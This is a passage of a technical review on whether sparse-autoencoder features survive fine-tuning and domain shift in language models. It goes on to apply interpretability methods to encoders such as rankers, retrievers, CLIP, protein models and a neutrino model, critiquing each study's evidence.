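To see what the changes had in common, Chopra subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, removed the average difference, and found the main directions of what remained. Direction $i$, with singular value $\sigma_i$, accounts for a share $\sigma_i^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ of the variation. At layer 7, the leading direction accounted for 68–89% of the variation, depending on the task. At layer 22, it accounted for only 17–33%, so the changes there were spread across more directions. Chopra doesn't report excluding tokens with unusually large activations, like those that distorted the base-to-chat comparisons, so the layer 7 figures could partly reflect a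 few such tokens.

Chopra then moved the original activations along each direction by one standard deviation of the drift and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model sorted the most affected features by topic. At layer 22, code features made up 40% of the most affected features for MultiNLI and 25% for GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. At layer 7, half of the most affected features for GSM8K were unrelated to any of the model's tasks. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features.

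These percentages come from very few features. Chopra kept only ten for each direction flagged as unusually disruptive, so 40% means four features out of ten, and 25% means five out of 20. Chopra also doesn't report what share of the whole dictionary concerns code, which would be the natural baseline.

The same counting rule also undermines the paper's conclusion that refusal training is unusual because it mainly affects early layers. Chopra counted 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but these totals are ten times the number of flagged directions, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By the similarity measures in the table, refusal training changed layer 22 the most, as did training on the other tasks.

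### Do the shifted features matter for the task?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They applied the same SAE to layer 25 before and after fine-tuning. The 100 features that changed the most accounted for 25% of the total change, a large share for so few features. Still, most of the change was spread across the rest of the SAE's dictionary.

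When the researchers set the most-changed features to zero, accuracy on a separate mathematics test fell quickly. Zeroing the same number of random features did little harm. This suggests that fine-tuning changed features the model uses for mathematics, but random features are a weak control. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given text, so zeroing them changes nothing. The features that shifted most on mathematics problems were probably among the most active there. Zeroing equally active features that had not shifted would be a better comparison.

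The researchers could also identify many of the shifted features before training. They put worked solutions from LIMO in the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning. The overlap was 62 for a coding dataset and 57 for a health dataset. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so these features must have already existed and responded to the training material. This is better evidence for reuse than the zeroing test, although an SAE for the original model could not have revealed new features.

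Zhang and colleagues used this to predict how fine-tuning on one domain would affect others. Let $h_j(x)$ be the strength of feature $j$ on a question $x$, and $h_j(c, x)$ its strength when worked examples $c$ come first. They selected the 100 features with the largest average change on the training data,

$$D = \mathrm{Top}_{100}\Big( \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \left(h_j(c,x) - h_j(x)\right)^2 \big] \Big),$$

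and then measured how much worked examples $\tilde c$ from another domain changed those same features on that domain's questions $\tilde x$:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x} \sum_{j \in D} \left(h_j(\tilde c, \tilde x) - h_j(\tilde x)\right)^2 .$$

A high score means that the two domains depend on the same features, so training on one should affect the other more. The correlation between this score and the actual change in test performance was above 0.75 in versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma trained on LIMO. For Qwen, it was 0.77 after training on the coding dataset and 0.71 after training on the health dataset.

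These correlations are probably too high, because the researchers tested only the domains where performance had changed the most and the least. Leaving out the middle of a range tends to strengthen a correlation. The score also predicts only the size of a change, and most changes were losses. After training on LIMO, Qwen lost 9.8% in engineering, 0.2% in law and even 2.9% in the mathematics part of the test. Llama 3 8B lost 3.7% in law, so the results for one model do not reliably predict those for another.

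The prediction failed for reinforcement learning, where worked examples did not identify the right features. When the researchers used the features that had actually shifted, the correlation was strong again. Shifted features therefore seem to be linked to performance in both kinds of training, but this method can forecast only the effects of fine-tuning on examples.

### When the model has changed too much for its old dictionary

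A forum study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested public SAEs on two specialized models, a first-generation Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code and a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. As in the 2024 base-to-chat experiment, the researchers left out a small number of unusually large activations when measuring how well the SAEs reconstructed the models' activations.

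| Model | Variance explained | Increase in loss from using the SAE | Similarity to base activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, base | 97% | 0.51 | – |
| Gemma 2B, Python | −1,027% | 4.21 | 0.669 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 68% | 0.15 | – |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 58% | 0.16 | 0.965 |

The Mistral SAE lost ten percentage points of explained variance, only slightly more than a comparable SAE lost after chat training. Its individual features also fired on much the same tokens in both models, with an average correlation of 0.96.

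The Gemma SAE failed on the coding model. Nearly half of its features never fired on the test text in the base model, but almost all of these fired at least weakly in the coding model. Only about 10% of ordinary features still had a correlation above 0.8 between the two models.

The study suggests that the SAE did poorly on the Python model because of the distance between the models' weights, rather than because of the code. The Python model started from Gemma's chat version, and a base SAE had already failed on that version for the same reason, so the problem probably arose before any training on Python. Running the same SAE on the chat version would have shown how much the Python training added to the problem.

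The similarity between activations indicated which SAE would fail, and it takes little compute to measure. But the study covered only two models, which is too few to show how low the similarity can go before an SAE becomes unusable.

Many commercial domain models are trained on far more than 817 or 2,000 examples. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examines Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by further training general models on very large amounts of code and mathematics. These models lost a small to moderate amount of their general knowledge. The mathematics models lost significantly more than the coding models, and larger models lost less than smaller ones. Wholesale replacement of their features is therefore unlikely, but a model can keep its general knowledge and still add many features for its specialty.

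### When the dictionary never covered the domain

The forum study used the general text the SAEs had been trained on, so it measured only how far the models had changed. An SAE can also fail on a domain because it never learned the relevant features. It has a limited number of entries, and training fills them with the features that most reduce the average error. A feature for a rare disease reduces the error on very few tokens, so the SAE may leave it out even if the model has it.

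Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, because they never changed the language model. They trained an SAE on layer 24 of the Qwen2.5-7B base model using general educational web text and tested it on other kinds of text. For each kind, they trained a small second SAE with 1,024 entries, five of them active at a time, to predict the error $x - \hat x$ that the general SAE left when reconstructing the activation $x$. They then added the second SAE's output to the general reconstruction.

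| Text | Variance explained by general SAE | With 1,024 added features |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| German | 55.9% | 73.3% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 34.8% | 69.5% |

The SAE lost almost 15 percentage points when moved from general text to chemistry, more than the Mistral SAE lost from training on mathematics. The drop also depends on which SAE is used. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B lost 12 points on chemistry but less than two on Russian.

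The added features were mostly about the domain. One responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, and the closest features in the general SAE concern numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, the small SAE could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. Retraining the general SAE on chemistry instead raised its score on chemistry to 83.7% but lowered its score on general text to 44.8%.

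O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained entire SAEs on medical text. They ran 195,000 exam and research questions (about 50 million tokens) through the general Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and trained the SAEs on activations from layer 20. Their SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs at the same number of active features.

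The features also differed. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis, femur fractures and the hair cells of the inner ear. The examples given for a Gemma Scope SAE on medical text include features for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of "get".

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether a linear function of the activation could predict each SAE's error. If it can, the SAE has probably missed features that a better dictionary could have captured. The medical SAEs had less predictable errors, which suggests that they missed less. Some of their advantage may still come from the format of exam questions, because features for multiple-choice options would lower the error without representing anything medical.

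In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) found direct signs of this problem. They started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, searched a general web corpus for similar text, and further trained a general SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. When the search matched meaning, the specialized SAE did better than one trained further on the whole corpus, both on physics papers and on physics questions in a different format. Matching keywords worked much less well on the questions. Training repeatedly on the original physics sample improved results on papers but made them worse on the questions.

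Lower error didn't make the features easier to interpret. That improved only when the researchers changed the training objective to emphasize the examples with the largest errors. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ of $N$, the new objective is

$$\tilde L = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i} \right).$$

For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. With $t = 1$ the new objective gives about 3.7, and with $t = 10$ about 4.9. When $t$ is high, the SAE can no longer achieve a low value on this objective if it reconstructs even one rare example badly.

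Muhamed and colleagues then tested whether better coverage helps with a practical task, using a classifier that sorts biographies into professors and nurses. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related features from a general SAE raised accuracy for the worst-served group, such as male nurses, from 24.4% to 76.0%. A specialized SAE, trained on text found by using five biographies as a guide, raised it to 88.5%. After the researchers retrained the classifier, the two SAEs gave almost the same result, 89.0% and 89.5%. A general SAE with gaps in its coverage can therefore be good enough if the classifier is retrained afterward.

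The experiments on physics, chemistry and medicine all found domain features in models without special training in those fields. This favors the view that specialized training reuses existing features. It also means that if a general SAE lacks a medical feature, that is weak evidence that medical training created the feature. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful dictionary either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error and used fewer active features than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

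### Feature labels can fail on new text

Even if the old dictionary reconstructs the domain model's activations well, its feature labels may be wrong for that model. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, and that text depends on the dataset they search.

Before SAEs became common, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron can appear to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset. They ran BERT, with no fine-tuning, on about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and looked for the ten sentences in each that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking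 something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. They also examined random directions in BERT's activations, which have no expected meaning. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences. Seeing a pattern in a direction's top sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the direction is more meaningful than a random one.

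Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbors and to share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ between datasets. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since they often disagreed.

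Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but this is still far more than the roughly 1 in 13 million expected if the four trends were independent coincidences.

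SAE features are usually more specific than BERT's neurons, so the illusion may be weaker for them, but researchers often label them in much the same way. O'Neill and colleagues call one of their medical features a "lapse" feature. It responds to "prolapse" in descriptions of heart valves and the uterus, and on insurance contracts it might respond to lapsed policies. Someone who had seen it only on medical text could reasonably have labeled it "displaced organs". A hospital or law firm that reuses a public dictionary should therefore check the labels of important features against its own documents, including passages that activate them only weakly.

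### An experiment that could settle the question

No study described here separates all three possible causes: new features, changed use of old features, and gaps in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues come closest with a crosscoder comparison, in which they found few or no new features in a medical version of Gemma. But a crosscoder can also have gaps. If its training text contains little medicine, it is unlikely to learn rare medical features, whether old or new.

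A better experiment would start with two copies of one general model. One copy would train on domain text and the other on an equal amount of general text, to show how much any further training changes the features. The researchers would then:

1. Train several SAEs with different random seeds on the parent's activations, using both general and domain text, so that the dictionaries cover the domain from the start.
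2. Measure the unexplained variance of these SAEs on the same domain text in the parent and both copies. Any increase in the domain copy beyond that in the other copy would be an effect of the domain training.
3. Train SAEs in the same way on the domain copy and look for features that appear with every seed but in none of the parent's SAEs. The ratio test that Minder and colleagues used could check whether the parent really lacks them.
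4. Remove those features from the domain copy and measure how much of its improvement disappears. For comparison, remove an equal number of equally active features that the parent shares.

If removing the new features eliminated most of the improvement and removing the shared ones did not, the domain training would have built features that the improvement depends on. If hardly any candidates survived the third step, or removing those that did made little difference, the improvement would have come mainly from features the parent model already had.

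Whether training on a domain reuses a model's existing features could depend on the domain. Reuse is most likely in medicine, because general models' pre-training data includes a lot of medical text. A company's private programming language, which is absent from that data, would be a much harder test of whether models reuse features.

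## Do the findings hold in encoders that classify, rank or embed?

Several standard interpretability tools depend on the model predicting the next token. A language model fine-tuned on medical notes still does this, but an encoder that classifies the same notes by diagnosis does not.

### What changes without a next token

The logit lens reveals little in a classifier, because the output layer covers only a few labels, and "loss recovered" is calculated from next-token loss. Researchers who study encoders therefore have to base a substitute measure on whatever the model outputs, such as a relevance score. Results based on different substitutes aren't comparable.

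A small output layer also ignores most of what the final vector contains. Suppose a spam filter's linear layer computes two scores from the vector $h$. The label probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores,

$$s_{\text{spam}} - s_{\text{ok}} = (w_{\text{spam}} - w_{\text{ok}}) \cdot h + b,$$

so only the position of $h$ along one direction matters. A feature at right angles to that direction in the final layer can be perfectly readable and have no effect on the classification. With $K$ labels there are at most $K-1$ directions that matter. A language model's final matrix has tens of thousands of rows, enough for every direction to count.

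Two-way attention makes it harder to trace where information comes from, because changing one token can change the vector at every position from the first attention layer on. Labeling features also takes more care, since a feature may be responding to a later word.

Many encoders compress the whole input into one vector, a step called pooling. Some put a special token, usually written CLS, at the start and use only its final vector. Information at other positions then affects the output only if an attention head has moved it to the CLS position. Other encoders average the vectors at all positions, so each token contributes directly. Pooling is useful for research because, if the output layer receives only the pooled vector, no information can bypass an intervention on it.

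### Text classifiers and embedding models

Much of the early research on transformer internals concerned encoders such as BERT. Its main tool was the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. In *Diagnosing Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) review studies from 2019 and 2020 that used probes, clustering and layer removal to examine how fine-tuning changes BERT. They also note that probes often do well on the activations of a network with random weights. A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from the activations, but the model may not use it. The older studies are therefore useful background, but they don't test whether the features and circuits of language models recur in encoders.

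Hsu and colleagues applied similar methods to five encoders of about 110 million parameters. They used 2,907 prostate cancer pathology reports for two tumor-grading tasks and two yes-or-no questions about the tumor's spread. They tested each encoder once with its weights frozen, training only a final linear layer, and once with full fine-tuning. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

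| Encoder | Pre-training text | Weights frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General | 0.493 | 0.924 |
| TNLR | General | 0.378 | 0.913 |
| BioBERT | General, then biomedical | 0.477 | 0.950 |
| Clinical BioBERT | General, then biomedical and clinical | 0.487 | 0.959 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical only | 0.494 | 0.913 |
| BERT with random weights | None | 0.421 | – |

With frozen weights, general-purpose BERT did as well as PubMedBERT, which was trained only on biomedical abstracts. Random weights scored 0.421, so none of the pre-trained encoders gave the linear layer much task-specific information, and the tie doesn't show that general models already have the features a medical task needs. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the scores, but the scores don't show whether it built new features or moved existing information into the vector that the final layer uses. The second is possible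 because pre-training does little to put information such as a tumor's grade in that vector.

PubMedBERT's weak result after fine-tuning came mostly from one grading task in which one class made up only 3% of the reports. PubMedBERT scored 0.770 on that task and Clinical BioBERT scored 0.959, though scores there varied a lot across the three runs.

In *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) later applied SAEs to classifiers fine-tuned to detect hate speech and deepfakes. These models are smaller than the ones SAE researchers usually study. The SAEs gave meaningful explanations of the concepts involved, but the researchers also found problems that they think must be solved before SAEs are useful in security. This is method transfer, because they didn't compare the concepts with those in a language model.

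Some papers with "classification" in the title don't test encoders. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) and *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, both use features from generative language models to classify text. Gallifant's group got F1 scores above 0.8, but those scores measure how well a generative model's features work for classification.

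There is some evidence that findings from language models recur in embedding models. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports feature splitting, first seen in language models, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. But feature splitting may reflect how SAEs work more than how the models do, because a larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions and any data with topics and subtopics would probably produce the pattern.

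In the same work, features of embeddings scored higher for interpretability than features of language-model activations. An embedding summarizes a whole document, so its features tend to concern topics, which are easier to describe than the role of a single word in a sentence. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the SAE matched the model's own features more closely.

### How a ranking model scores documents

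The most complete circuit known in an encoder comes from search. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a 12-layer version of MiniLM that takes a query and a document together and outputs one relevance score. They suspected that it had learned something like BM25, a formula that search engines have used for decades:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\; \frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d) + k\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{\ell}\,\right)}.$$

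Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. For a document of average length with $k = 1$, one occurrence counts 1, two count 1.33 in total and three count 1.5.

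The researchers made pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For example, they added either a second "Quebec" or the related word "Toronto" to "Quebec is a small city in Canada". They used path patching, a refinement of activation patching in which only one chosen later component responds to the activation copied into an earlier one. The change in the relevance score measures the direct connection between the two.

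They found three groups of attention heads:

1. Thirteen "matching" heads in layers 0 to 8 attend strongly to copies of the same word and weakly to words with similar meanings. The strength of their attention had an average correlation of 0.50 with similarity in meaning, against 0.13 for other heads.
2. Two heads in layers 8 and 9 spread information about the rarer query words to the other query words.
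3. Four heads in layer 10 gather the results at the CLS position. One concentrates on the rarest query words and another on the most common.

The table of word vectors that the model starts from encodes word rarity. The strongest single direction in that table had a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency (IDF), a standard measure of rarity. Editing a word's value along this direction to make it look rarer mostly raised the scores of documents containing the word, and the opposite edit mostly lowered them. These edits are better evidence than the correlation alone because they show that the model uses the direction.

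To test the whole account, they predicted the ranker's scores with a linear formula that used only the attention of the 13 matching heads and the rarity values. Across 12 search datasets, the formula's predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the ranker's actual scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. They also report that the formula kept 88% of the ranker's performance on a standard measure of ranking quality. That figure is less impressive, because a formula with random inputs kept about 69%. The test only reordered ten documents that BM25 had already selected, so even a bad ordering scored fairly well.

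The circuit is incomplete because Lu and colleagues left out the feed-forward layers. They also studied only one model, and only after it had been trained to rank, so the matching heads could have existed before that training.

Still, this is one of the better cases of a language-model mechanism recurring in an encoder. Language models have "duplicate token" heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the ranker's matching heads do much the same thing in both directions. Induction heads also depend on finding a repeated token, but they then copy the token that followed it, whereas the ranker adds up the matches. This is roughly what one would expect if data and objective determine which mechanisms form, because finding repeated words helps with both ranking and predicting text, while copying the next word helps only with prediction.

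### Gender and relevance in the same heads

Search engines that handle millions of documents often use bi-encoders, which turn the query and each document into separate vectors and compare them. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) examined five of these models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*. They used 118 gender-neutral queries, along with male, female and neutral versions of documents, to look for the components that made the versions score differently.

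The difference began in the vectors for the gendered words, and how it developed in later layers depended on pooling. In a model that uses the CLS vector, the gendered words mattered less in later layers and the CLS position mattered more, so attention had apparently moved the information there. There was no sign of such movement in a model that averages all positions, where the gendered words remained about equally important throughout. Both models were versions of DistilBERT, a six-layer encoder, so a researcher who studied only one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

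Path patching identified five heads in the last two layers. Removing them reduced the score differences overall, but not for some of the document pairs with the largest differences. In those pairs, the neutral word, such as "partner", also appeared in the query. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads carry information about both gender and matching words, and compare them with the layer 10 heads in the MiniLM ranker.

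The comparison is loose because a bi-encoder processes the document without seeing the query, so its heads can't match words between the two the way the MiniLM ranker does. The researchers found that these heads attend more to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones, but that may be because those words are central to a relevant document's topic. The bi-encoder does have a similar group of late heads that collect information for the final vector.

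The researchers also tried steering with the average difference in activations between male and female versions of the documents. When they added this direction to the outputs of the late heads, one sign favored the female versions and the other favored the male ones, as intended. When they added it to the word vectors, the gap between the versions shrank with either sign, so the intervention could have been mostly adding noise. The experiment used 100 documents and did not measure whether steering made the search results worse, which is a real risk if the same heads also carry relevance information.

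### CLIP after fine-tuning

CLIP's image encoder, which doesn't generate text, allows a direct test of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) still works after the model it was trained on is fine-tuned. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE on the encoder's final vectors, fine-tuned the encoder to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and applied the same SAE again.

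After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE's unexplained variance rose from 0.22 to 1.28, meaning its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the mean, and only 19% of the original features remained active. For comparison, unexplained variance rose from 0.32 to 0.39 when the SAE trained on the Mistral base model was applied to the chat model.

A simple rotation of the vectors can't explain this result, though it could ruin an SAE without changing anything important. CKA, the similarity measure used to compare language and vision models, ignores rotations, and it also fell, from 1 to 0.40. The vectors probably changed so much partly because the training objective changed. Chat training still rewards next-token prediction, whereas nothing in ImageNet training requires CLIP's vectors to keep matching captions. The comparison with Mistral is not exact, because that experiment used a middle layer,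 and later layers tend to change more.

Morelli and colleagues then added a penalty to keep the old features in use. Let $r^0$ and $r$ be the encoder's vectors for an image before and during fine-tuning, and let $s^0$ and $s$ be the strengths of their $p$ SAE features. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \left\lVert (r - r^0) - W_{\text{dec}}(s - s^0) \right\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p} \sum_{j:\, s^0_j = 0} |s_j| .$$

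The second term penalizes any change that the old dictionary can't express. The third penalizes features that were inactive on the image before fine-tuning. Features that were already active can become stronger or weaker without penalty. The table compares this method with others, including a plain penalty on the size of the change. "Shifted images" are sketches, unusual photographs and other variations on ImageNet.

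| Fine-tuning | Unexplained variance | Features kept | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 100% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary | 1.28 | 19% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Ordinary, then averaged with the original weights | 0.65 | 43% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| With a penalty on any change | 0.23 | 67% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| With the SAE penalty | 0.25 | 78% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

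(The accuracy figures for ordinary fine-tuning and for averaged weights come from earlier papers, so the models may not be exactly the ones whose features the researchers measured.)

With the SAE penalty, fine-tuning mostly re-weighted existing features. In one example, a picture of a pirate ship activated both the "schooner" and "pirate ship" features in the original encoder, which gave the wrong answer because the schooner feature was stronger. After fine-tuning, both features were still active, but the pirate ship feature was stronger.

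The penalty was designed to make fine-tuning re-weight existing features, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning does so naturally. Without the penalty, most of the old features disappeared. But the penalized model was also slightly more accurate, so CLIP didn't need new features to learn ImageNet. Proponents of reuse often infer what training will do from the features a model already has, and that inference fails here. The original dictionary can be reused directly in this encoder if fine-tuning includes a penalty that preserves the old features.

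ImageNet shows everyday objects, many of which probably appeared in CLIP's captioned training photographs. The original CLIP scored only 8.7 out of 100 on iWildCam, a harder set of wildlife camera images. Fine-tuning with the SAE penalty raised the score to 49.6, compared with 47.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers measured feature overlap only on ImageNet, so it isn't clear how many of the original features the wildlife model kept.

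### When the output ignores the features

Steering Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature worked because the feature affected what the model wrote. An encoder's features may not affect its output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) gives an example from PolarBERT, a small BERT-like model for IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice.

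IceCube's sensors record pulses of light when a neutrino interacts in or near the detector. PolarBERT treats each pulse as a token. It was pre-trained to identify masked sensors and predict the total amount of light, then fine-tuned to estimate the direction the neutrino came from. The researchers trained a TopK-style SAE with 1,024 entries on the model's final 256-dimensional CLS vector. The SAE's reconstructions explained 99.4% of the variance. Using them in place of the original vector moved the predicted direction by only 0.65° on average, compared with about 56° when the vector was replaced with its mean.

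The researchers named a feature only if it separated two kinds of event in data they had not used to find it, and still did so after they matched the events on brightness, number of pulses and direction. They matched the events to avoid labeling a feature "clean signal" when it only detected many pulses. Most of the 1,024 entries matched none of the concepts they tested. The best one activated on bright events with little noise. It distinguished these from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which fell to 0.79 after matching. Similar features appeared in SAEs trained with three other random seeds.

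They then removed features and measured the effect on the direction estimate. They also froze the encoder, trained a second output layer to predict how wrong the direction estimate would be, and repeated the removals.

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 features linked to clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
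| 135 features linked to noisy events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

Removing the bright-and-clean feature changed the direction estimate by 0.034°, about as much as removing unrelated features that were active equally often (0.024°). Even if the whole change fell on the roughly 14% of events where the feature is active, it would be about a quarter of a degree on those events. Increasing the features instead of removing them also had no effect. In one of the four SAEs, removing the clean group changed the output by about 10°, but the researchers trace this to a single feature that had no clear meaning and that the reconstruction depended on.

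The same feature strongly affected the predicted error. A change of +0.31 on the logarithmic scale multiplies the predicted error (plus one degree) by $e^{0.31} \approx 1.36$, so the model predicted larger errors without this indicator of a clean event. The predicted error was also useful for selecting events. Keeping the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error reduced the median direction error from 51.3° to 3.2°, while keeping the brightest 20% reduced it only to 20.2°.

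This makes physical sense, since brightness is a strong indicator of how reliable an estimate is but a weak one of where the neutrino came from. It also means that an encoder with several outputs can use a feature for one output and not for another. A hospital that finds a readable "tumor size" feature in its classifier therefore can't assume that the diagnosis depends on it.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also compared the encoder before and after fine-tuning. A linear probe for total light explained 99.7% of the variance before and 96.0% after, while probes for position in the detector did about equally well. The high score for total light before fine-tuning was likely, because pre-training had explicitly taught the model to predict it. The small decline suggests that the model loses some unused information during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning caused a much larger loss in CLIP.

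The neutrino study shows that interpretability methods can transfer. It also tests one of the main assumptions researchers bring from language models, that changing a clear feature will change the output, and finds that this holds for one output but not for another. Such checks may matter more in some layers than others. In the image encoder DINOv2, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched features between SAEs trained with different seeds and found that removing either feature of a matched pair had the same effect more often in layer 11 than in layer 6.

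### Features of proteins

Among encoders, SAEs have become most popular in protein models. ESM-2 was trained much like BERT, but on protein sequences, with amino acids as tokens. It learned to fill in the roughly 15% of amino acids that were hidden. It was given no information about proteins' shapes, but *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that its activations contain some. That study trained SAEs with 10,240 entries on the 320-dimensional residual stream of the smallest ESM-2 and looked for features that correspond to local geometry.

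According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), an earlier project, InterPLM, found thousands of interpretable features in ESM-2, including some for binding sites and structural motifs. The enzyme study uses an SAE for a newer, 6-billion-parameter model. That SAE has 16,384 entries, of which 64 are active on each amino acid, and its developers have run it on 6.8 billion proteins.

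Activations in protein encoders therefore also seem to break down into sparse, readable features. These features could hardly be the same as a language model's, because a binding site has no counterpart in English. This fits the view that the training data determines which features form. A model that represents where a binding site is can predict a hidden amino acid more accurately, so training should favor such a feature.

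But labels can mislead here too. Some amino acids are more common in helices than elsewhere, so a feature that seems to detect helices might only detect those amino acids, which requires no information about structure. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) introduces a check for this in ESMFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold. The check, called a "residue-identity control," tests whether the amino acid's identity alone could account for a feature's apparent meaning.

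### Readable features in untrained transformers

The same problem exists for text and affects nearly every SAE result in this field. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. If SAEs find equally readable features in these models, readability can't be evidence of what training produced.

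They compared several versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: the trained model, the model before training, and the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. One variant randomized everything except the word vectors and the output matrix. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, explained each feature from examples, then used the explanation to judge which highlighted words activated the feature.

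In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random-weight versions overlapped. Explained variance was often similar too. In the smallest models, the random-weight versions scored noticeably lower.

Random transformers can do this because each word starts with its own vector, and random layers scramble the vectors but leave them distinguishable. An SAE can then find a direction that activates on a single word. The explanation "activates on the word *serendipitous*", for example, is correct and gets a high score, although the model has computed nothing interesting. Giving the trained model a fresh random vector each time a word appeared lowered scores almost to chance, which confirmed that consistent word vectors matter.

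A different measure did separate the models. If $p(t)$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

is 0 for a feature that activates on a single token and 3 for one that activates equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low.

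Heap and colleagues tested causal language models, so their figures don't carry over exactly to encoders. It is mildly reassuring that most of the encoders discussed here are small, because random weights did worse in small models. The kind of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its words are already sparse and meaningful before a model processes them. Proteins use only about 20 types of amino acid, so a protein model with random weights might give different results from a random chess or text model.

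The control weakens some encoder results much more than others. High interpretability scores for text embeddings and readable concepts in a hate-speech detector might also appear in an untrained model. The ranking circuit is safer because a ranker with random weights wouldn't produce sensible document scores to explain with patching.

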